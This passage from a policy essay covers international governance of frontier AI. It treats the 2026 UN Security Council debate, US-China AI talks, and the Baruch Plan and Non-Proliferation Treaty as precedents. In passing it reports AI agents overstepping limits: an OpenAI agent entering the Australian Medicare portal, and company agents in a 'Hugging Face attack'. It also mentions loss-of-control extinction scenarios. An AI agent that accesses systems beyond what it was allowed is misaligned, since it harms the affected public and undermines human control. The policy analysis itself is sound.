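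Bengio was the harshest about the companies. He said they admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions. He called for licensing frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made almost the same retort to the companies, but he uses it to argue against regulation, while Bengio thinks governments should step in because the companies choose not to stop.

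Among the permanent members, Britain and France wanted common rules. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not ignore the heads of the AI companies "because they are right". He wanted a single set of global standards to make AI development safe (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global structures. Instead, he offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology.

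Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for countries to give development and security equal weight. This sounds closer to the British position than the American one. But Business Today also quotes him condemning an "us-versus-them clique" and some powers' use of monopoly to keep their technological edge, presumably a reference to American limits on chip sales. He also said countries should be free to choose whose AI they use, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. China was asking for wider access as well as safety, and nothing in these remarks suggests it would accept a limit on its own developers.

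Russia's deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Russia as well as the United States might therefore veto a binding resolution, and a change of mind in Washington might not be enough to pass it.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

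The General Assembly has been able to act where the Council has not. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's capabilities and risks, and write a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

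The panel's output in 2026 included the July preliminary report and the brief on the Hugging Face attack. The panel also gave Bengio his seat before the Council. But a request to the panel could produce at most a finding, and because the panel can't demand documents, it depends on what companies and outside investigators choose to publish.

At the Global Dialogue, governments, companies and others discuss such findings and compare policies. Guterres launched it in New York in September 2025, with formal meetings to follow in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Unlike the Council, the Dialogue gives every country a seat, but it has no power to impose rules. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British research institute, called the arrangement a "symbolic triumph".

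Observers compare the pair to the UN's climate panel and its yearly climate conferences. Encouragingly, governments agreed a framework treaty in 1992, two years after the climate panel's first report, but global emissions kept rising for decades. An expert panel can help governments agree that a problem exists, but they can still disagree for a long time about who should bear the cost of solving it.

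In the November debate, Guterres went further and proposed common basic standards and shared methods for assessing risk that would lead to a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc*. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because the law holds manufacturers responsible. However, his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to persuade the member states.

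### Talks between the United States and China

Trump rejects any "globalist" control of AI but has been more willing to make promises to Xi Jinping. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls these talks the two countries' first AI dialogue. They were the first under Trump, but officials from both countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

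At the summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet by November. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

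A channel also lets governments share only what they already know. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal in June, and the prime minister announced it in September. For a warning to reach another government within hours, companies would have to detect incidents quickly and report them to their own governments immediately, which probably requires national laws.

Bessent leads these talks for the United States and gave the fullest account of their aims on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions, because the two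 countries' interests would not always coincide. The exchange of testing methods is the item on his list most relevant to extinction risk. It might also be the most awkward, since a rival can learn a lot about hacking from a good test for dangerous hacking ability.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). According to VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*,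 2026).

Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons but is harder to enforce. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which actions count as major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds counts as involved.

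The understanding would reduce the danger of an AI system starting or escalating a war by itself. It would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because those agents belonged to a company and no army had deployed them. The standard extinction scenario also starts with a company's agents, so an agreement limited to military decisions would not address most of it.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super", and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) says the two governments had not announced what the guardrails would contain or when they would negotiate them. While in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi had also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin, the leader of a third permanent member of the Security Council. According to STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results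 and AI Plans* (2026), its four commitments concerned UN reform, energy supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI.

The next chance for a written agreement was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where officials expected Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time in 2026. The summit itself offered little room for a wider agreement on AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had thinned out the agenda by July and that sources described the event as a "backdrop" for the two leaders' meeting.

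Britain takes over the G20 in 2027 and plans to make AI central to the agenda, including Miliband's global standards and the "Manchester Compact" that Andy Burnham has promised. As host, Britain can set the agenda but can't force other members to agree. In November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit. They could act without the United States again in 2027, but standards for frontier AI would achieve little if they didn't cover the American companies.

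### A forum for everyone or for two

The veto is the strongest reason to begin with the United States and China. The Council can't bind either country without its consent, so a binding resolution would need a deal between them anyway. Two governments can also move faster, and can share sensitive information that they would never give to all 193 UN members. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, says many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. More than three years of Council meetings on AI have produced no decision, while Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel at a single summit.

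But they agreed on little, and the agreement depends heavily on two men who could change their minds. It also leaves out nearly all the people who would die in an AI catastrophe. In September 2025 Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the Council for a global framework because a few countries and companies held so much power over everyone else. A deal between the two leading powers might reduce the danger, or it might mainly protect their lead. Countries outside the talks would have no way to tell which, and some of them will eventually be able to build frontier models.

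Supporters of the UN also say that its debates change what governments feel able to defend. The NYU Center on International Cooperation thinks that when states keep repeating an idea, such as meaningful human control, it can gradually become customary international law. That may be happening with weapons, but there is little sign of it in the American view of global controls on AI, which the United States rejected before the Council in September 2025 and again in September 2026. Trump began to speak of guardrails only in November, after a series of domestic technology outages over which the White House's cyber director lost his job. The outages are a more likely cause than anything he heard from the UN, though his talks with Xi may also have mattered.

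The two approaches can work together. The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before the General Assembly endorsed it. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, says the UN isn't driving the global discussion of AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". Someone making a request in late 2026 could start by asking Washington and Beijing for a written list of the incidents each must report through the new channel. The two governments could agree on a list without a treaty or a Security Council vote, and the General Assembly could then recommend it to other countries.

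## Atomic energy before Congress and the United Nations, 1945 to 1949

In the 1940s, scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb asked the US Congress to put civilians in charge of atomic energy, and asked the new United Nations to put it under international control. Congress did most of what they wanted within a year. The UN talks ended without an agreement after more than three years, and by then the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

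### Private appeals before Hiroshima

Years before anyone could build an atomic bomb, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. In 1939 he lobbied the US government to start a bomb programme because he feared that Germany would build one first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Katja Grace, finds that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success. His campaign made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to, but it probably also contributed to later censorship.

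Secrecy eventually hindered Szilard. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, and kept its parts from sharing information. In late 1944 and early 1945 Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find good uranium ore and build a bomb fairly quickly. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, agreed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period written with AI in mind, describes how secrecy rules stifled all three. In May 1945 Szilard took his worries to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage.

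Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist and Nobel laureate, met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating international control. Roosevelt disliked disagreeing with people to their faces, so Bohr left believing that he had made an impression. But the meeting mostly left Roosevelt wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, and Churchill said Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

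Bohr asked two leaders to give up an advantage but could tell them little about what they would get in return. His memorandum for Roosevelt warned of an arms race and called for openness, but it did not explain how anyone would check an agreement or what would happen to uranium mines and existing weapons. More detail might not have helped. In September 1944 Bush and Conant, both trusted insiders, proposed international inspections and warned that other countries could catch up within four years, but little serious planning followed until after Hiroshima. Because the bomb was secret, no legislator or voter could press the government to take these warnings seriously.

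### The scientists' campaign in Congress

After August 1945 the scientists could argue in public. In October members of Congress introduced the army-backed May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. Bush, Conant and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supported it. Most rank-and-file atomic scientists opposed it. Between October and December about thirty of them came to Washington, where they lobbied Congress, gave interviews and spoke on the radio.

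Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired a special committee whose hearings gave these critics an official audience. In December he introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. One argument for it was that other countries would see a military programme as a sign that the United States mainly wanted weapons. Groves may have unintentionally helped the critics that autumn, when he shocked the audience at a public hearing by remarking that an atomic war would cause "only" 40 million American casualties.

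The scientists also tried to correct many Americans' belief that a single "atomic secret" would let anyone who learned it build a bomb. They pointed out that the basic physics was already public and that the real obstacles were industrial skill and money. This had little effect. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret, although 90 per cent thought the country couldn't keep it for long.

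In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies had been at work in Canada and the United States, and support for military control grew again. Groves may have leaked the story, though it could also have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. Congress settled on a compromise, the Atomic Energy Act, which it passed in July and President Truman signed in August. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study that the Congressional Research Service prepared for a House subcommittee, describes its main provisions:

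- A full-time civilian Atomic Energy Commission made the decisions. The president appointed its members with the Senate's consent, and a military committee could advise it on weapons.
- The government owned fissile material and licensed the plants that worked with it.
- The Act created a category of "restricted data", mostly about weapons and fissile material, and set punishments for anyone who passed such data on in order to harm the United States or help a foreign country.
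- American officials could not exchange information with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.
- If the United States joined an international agreement that conflicted with the Act, the agreement would take precedence.

The campaign changed who ran the programme, but the programme continued to produce bombs. The United States had about seven atomic bombs at the end of 1946 and 50 by 1948. The scientists had not asked Congress to stop production because they hoped the UN would do that. Still, even the most successful hearings on atomic energy did not slow the technology down, which is relevant to anyone who expects hearings to have that effect.

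The Act also ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. In secret agreements of 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised each other to work together on atomic energy, including after the war. The two governments were already at odds over this promise before the Act passed, because Truman had told the British in April 1946 that he took it to cover only basic science. The Act made it illegal to keep the promise as the British understood it, though most members of Congress had never heard of the promise. Britain developed a bomb on its own and tested it in 1952.

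The fight also diverted effort from international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into civilian control at home than into studying the plans for international control. The dispute also divided the parties, and Republicans who sided with the military over the Act tended to side with it against international control too.

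### The plan for an international authority

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission on atomic energy, and Stalin agreed the next month. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution, without a dissenting vote. The commission was to propose ways to share basic science, keep atomic energy peaceful, eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals, and use inspection and other means to protect countries that complied. Its members were the countries on the Security Council plus Canada. At the Soviet Union's request, the commission answered on security matters to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

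In Washington, Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to lead a committee on American policy. Acheson's committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Oppenheimer was the board's only physicist and did much of the drafting.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued that inspections would not be enough. Uranium for a power station and uranium for a bomb go through many of the same stages, so an inspector at a national plant would have to work out what its owners intended to do with the material. The report therefore proposed taking the dangerous stages away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and the plants that produced fissile material. Countries could still do research and run power stations.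 If a country opened its own enrichment plant, the plant itself would be a violation, so nobody would need to prove what it was for.

The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory, no single country would get everything.

The plan relied partly on denaturing, Oppenheimer's suggestion to add another isotope to reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. The report conceded that a country with enough skill could reverse this. Soon after publication, Groves and several scientists correctly criticised the idea as impractical. The report also did not settle what would happen to the existing American bombs, and it deliberately left out punishments. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history, explains that the consultants did not want to imply distrust of the Soviet Union.

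Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. This was sensible politics, because Byrnes had angered senators the previous winter by leaving them out of his atomic diplomacy. But Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Members of Acheson's committee and the board of consultants declined to continue under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him.

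On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He kept the Authority but let private companies do the mining and refining. He also added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that he wanted a simple majority to decide. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal, which reversed the order by putting disarmament first.

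| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Set up the Authority and share information in stages | Survey uranium resources, including Soviet ones | Ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns them | Private companies run them under supervision | No international ownership |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift international penalties | Each country's own laws |
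| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Does not apply to punishment | Applies |
| American bombs | Fate unclear | Destroyed once the Authority is in place | Destroyed at the start |

### Stalemate and the Soviet test

Baruch made the veto his main issue, which was probably a mistake. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they thought necessary, even by going to war, without the Security Council's permission. Baruch also stressed the veto so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise on it.

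The commission asked its scientists whether control was technically possible. In autumn 1946, they reported that they had found no scientific reason to think it was impossible. The Soviet member called their conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because nearly all the information came from the United States.

The Soviet position then moved a little. One of the delegation's scientific advisers had warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any kind of checking. In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested that the delegation propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* includes the cables. In it, the historian David Holloway cautions that they don't show that either man thought an agreement was possible or desirable. The inspectors would also have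 answered to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of December the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The commission could not put the plan into effect itself, so the report went to the Security Council, which sent the matter back in March 1947. The Soviet Union voted against a second report that September, and in May 1948 the commission told the Council that it had reached an impasse.

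That summer, the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution to approve all the reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6 in the autumn, but the vote had no practical effect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in November the Assembly agreed to suspend the talks.

### Why the talks failed

The order of the steps may have been the hardest problem. If the Baruch Plan had collapsed after its first stage, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet uranium was, while the Soviet Union would have gained nothing comparable. If the Soviet plan had collapsed after its first stage, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether Soviet scientists were building some, and the Soviet Union would still have had the larger army. Each government wanted the order that protected it if the other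 cheated. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go ahead.

Overlapping stages might have narrowed the gap. In December 1945 the State Department drew up a plan that let a new stage start before the previous one was complete. But only one side had bombs, so no exchange could leave both equally safe at every point.

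Inspection was almost as difficult. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet facilities were, and therefore what to bomb. It was reasonable for Soviet leaders to fear this. An American military plan of January 1946 named 17 Soviet cities as targets, and several American generals wanted to attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when this would be best for humanity. That is fair, but it makes the refusal sound like pride. Soviet leaders also had a military reason to refuse, which would have remained even if the loss of sovereignty had been made to look smaller.

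Secrecy made the American monopoly on the bomb look more durable than it was. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one, and few people had enough information to contradict him. Truman believed him, and so had little reason to bargain the weapon away. Better information might not have led to an agreement, though. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress could instead have prompted a preventive war.

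Historians also disagree about how much openness helped rivals. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth report, an account of how scientists had developed the bomb. Wu says it did not contain enough to help a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe, who could draw on later research, say that it was especially useful to the Soviet project and that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 translated copies.

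The United States and the Soviet Union were also losing trust in each other over disputes that had little to do with atomic energy, such as those over Poland and Iran. By the middle of 1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

It is therefore unclear whether either side ever wanted a deal. Most historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite think that Baruch was at best weakly committed and preferred no agreement to one that required the United States to give up anything substantial. Shane Maddock calls the Baruch Plan an obvious propaganda ploy. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before anyone had offered him a plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, but added that Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't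 either. Continued work on the bomb during the talks doesn't show whether either government would have refused to disarm on any terms, because a government willing to disarm only if its rival did would also have kept building.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the talks, and think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. Wu puts more blame on the Americans, who in her view relied too much on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Her criticism is fair, but it is hard to think of a plan in 1946 that would have satisfied both Stalin and the US Senate.

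### Lessons for AI from a single case

Writers on AI disagree about what to learn from this history. Zaidi and Dafoe first draw an encouraging lesson, that proposals normally seen as naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacular enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But they warn that support for such proposals is often shallow and fades quickly. They also suggest that advocates seek out officials about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, pressed for international control just before he retired, when it could do him little harm.

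Several works in Hatz's review focus on particular mistakes. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got past security even at Los Alamos. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system and rely on secrecy for the time to finish it, because rivals would be close behind. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. On this reading, an American plan that began by counting China's AI chips would repeat Baruch's mistake.

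Other writers disagree about how ambitious international control of AI should be. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal report's idea of international control, because AI may need something on that scale. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. The events of 1946 don't settle the disagreement, because they are consistent with both positions.

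Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this problem. They treat the episode as a single observation, which one large shock could have changed, and advise readers to learn more from how people behaved along the way than from the outcome. That seems right. One case can show that something is possible, such as a country with a monopoly on a weapon formally offering to give it up, but not how often such offers fail.

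The number of causes makes this worse. If several of them were each enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, we can't tell from its failure which would defeat an agreement between the United States and China, where only some would be present. The evidence on how secrecy distorts decisions is stronger, because it did so repeatedly within the episode. For instance, the planners who chose those 17 cities assumed that they would have 196 bombs.

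The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, warns against any simple analogy. Most nuclear crises have involved disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lies, although people often say that this line is clear for nuclear technology and not for AI. She also observes that governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. They did not set up the IAEA until 1957, and its powers were much weaker than those Acheson and Lilienthal had proposed for their Authority.

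## The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its proposed AI versions

The Baruch Plan would have put every country's most dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was much less ambitious, since it let five countries keep their bombs. Nearly every state has since joined it. Most proposals for an AI treaty borrow some part of the NPT's bargain, but the strictest would also bind the leading countries, which the NPT never did.

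### How agreement became possible after 1949

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. He called this "Atoms for Peace". Congress changed the Atomic Energy Act the next year so that Americans could share civilian nuclear technology abroad, and the agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957. It never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described, but it gave countries a reason to accept inspectors because it also helped them use nuclear technology. Countries with advanced nuclear industries also got secure seats on its board. They hold 13 of the 35 seats, and the member states elect the other 22, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

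Atoms for Peace also spread the means of making bombs. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on. The American programme helped more of them build plants that could produce bomb fuel.

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, had been urging the UN General Assembly since 1958 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that asked nuclear states not to hand over their weapons or the information needed to make them, and asked other states not to make or acquire any. The resolution wasn't binding, and governments took more than six years to turn it into a treaty, but Articles I and II of the NPT contain much the same promises. The Irish resolution is probably the best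 precedent for a small country that wants to raise AI in the General Assembly.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, they and Britain signed a treaty in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because the three countries couldn't agree on inspections. The US Senate approved it that September by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 votes more than the two thirds required. President Kennedy had promised the military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests in return for their support, so the treaty did more to reduce radioactive fallout than to slow the arms race.

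Talks on non-proliferation then stalled over an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews. Soviet leaders feared that the fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. In early 1966 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on a resolution by Senator John Pastore, a Rhode Island Democrat, which praised President Johnson's efforts to reach a treaty and supported further efforts. The Senate passed it in May by 84 votes to 0. The resolution changed no law, but it gave Johnson less reason to fear that senators would punish him for giving up the fleet, and he dropped the plan by the end of the year. This example is encouraging for people who want hearings on AI, although these hearings helped a president who already wanted a treaty.

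In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons, including Mexico, then negotiated a firmer promise of peaceful nuclear technology and a separate article on disarmament. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the US Senate's vote on the treaty until March 1969, when it consented to ratification by 83 to 15.

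In a study that Hatz reviews, Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This seems to be the main difference from 1946. American and Soviet leaders needed to trust each other less under the NPT, because neither country had to give up a weapon or let inspectors into its military plants.

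Some later nuclear treaties did worse in the Senate. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. In 2010 it approved New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, by 71 to 26, only six votes more than the two-thirds it needed. An AI treaty would also need a two-thirds vote.

### The treaty as an exchange

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the five permanent members of the Security Council qualify. The table shows what the main articles require of these five and of everyone else.

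| Article | Who gives | What they give | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five | A promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help other countries make them | Countries that fear a new nuclear neighbour |
| II | All other members | A promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | Their neighbours, and the five, who keep their advantage |
| III | All other members | Acceptance of IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material | Everyone who wants evidence that they keep Article II |
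| IV | Members with advanced nuclear industries | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | Members without such industries |
| VI | All members, but mainly the five | A promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Members without the bomb |
| X | A member that wants to leave | Three months' notice and its reasons | The other members and the Security Council |

Article I requires very little of the five nuclear-weapon states, since they rarely want to give their weapons away. Article II requires more of the other members, but a country that would build a bomb only if its neighbour did also gains from the neighbour's promise not to build one. Such countries may value these mutual promises more than their bargain with the five.

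Article III also forbids all members to export nuclear material to countries without the bomb unless safeguards cover it. The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept safeguards. West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so the United States and Britain offered to open some of their own civilian plants to inspection.

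Article IV describes peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right" and does not rule out enriching uranium. As Robichaud points out in Asterisk, this means a country can come very close to having a weapon without breaking the treaty. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, so it's hard to show that any country has broken it.

Article X lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea cited this clause when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. The article also limited the treaty to 25 years unless members extended it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the countries without the bomb lost their best means of pressing the five recognized nuclear powers to disarm. In return, they got regular reviews, a promise to finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass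 destruction.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

The forecasts are a poor baseline for judging how much of the difference between 25 and nine is due to the treaty. According to Asterisk, the US Central Intelligence Agency predicted that one more country could get the bomb between 1966 and 1976, but a year after India's 1974 test it listed ten candidates. The early treaty was also weak. Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence, which signals a boundary but stops nobody. France and China did not join until 1992, and several countries with weapons programmes stayed out.

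He thinks the later success had several causes. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that gave up the bomb. Export controls and inspections made a weapon slower and more expensive to build, and governments that tried anyway risked sanctions or attack. He suspects a norm against having nuclear weapons mattered even more, since most leaders came to see little use in them.

The secret forecast behind Kennedy's warning allows a rough comparison of these explanations. In it, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built one, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. Three of the four that abstained were American allies. India, Israel and South Africa had no formal guarantee from a nuclear power, and China was falling out with its Soviet ally. This fits the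 view that alliances account for much of the restraint. But Sweden abstained without an alliance, and Britain and France built bombs despite having one, so alliances can't be the whole explanation.

Financial cost probably explains less about which countries have nuclear weapons. North Korea and Pakistan built them despite being poor, while Germany and Japan could easily have paid for them but did not build them. The political consequences probably matter more, and the treaty helped make them more severe.

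The best evidence that the treaty works is that no country has tested its first bomb while belonging to it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, South Africa joined after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. However, a government that wanted a bomb had good reason not to join, so the record may partly reflect which countries chose to join rather than the treaty's effect on them. The treaty probably helped most in undecided countries, where a promise from the neighbours and the prospect of inspections could persuade the government not to build a bomb.

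### The complaint of inequality and the 2026 review

Countries without the bomb have long complained that they keep their side of the bargain while the five do not. Arsenals have shrunk greatly since the Cold War, but nearly six decades after the treaty's signing none of the five has disarmed. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states together had 12,241 in January 2025. Some countries are now enlarging their arsenals, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

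The NPT's members review the treaty roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They last succeeded in 2010. The latest conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May 2026 without agreement, the third failure in a row. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

The immediate dispute was over a sentence in the draft saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected that a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites was no longer in the text. But Viet said more than one section had caused difficulties, and Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*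 (2026) mentions differences over disarmament. Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START.

*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that such conferences shouldn't focus on regional issues, which also caused the failures of 2015 and 2022. Following this advice might produce more final documents, but it wouldn't settle the argument over disarmament. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thinks verbal support for the treaty is strong but its foundations are "cracking" because of the major powers' inaction. The treaty remains in force without a final document, and its members have not left in protest. Still, anyone who copies its bargain for AI should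 expect vague promises by the leading countries to cause resentment for decades.

### An AI agency and a chip agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes one of the most direct AI versions of the nuclear bargain. His International AI Agency would have the same two aims as the IAEA. It would set safety standards for frontier AI and monitor whether countries and companies kept them, and it would spread the benefits of AI, for instance by helping members with skills and computing infrastructure.

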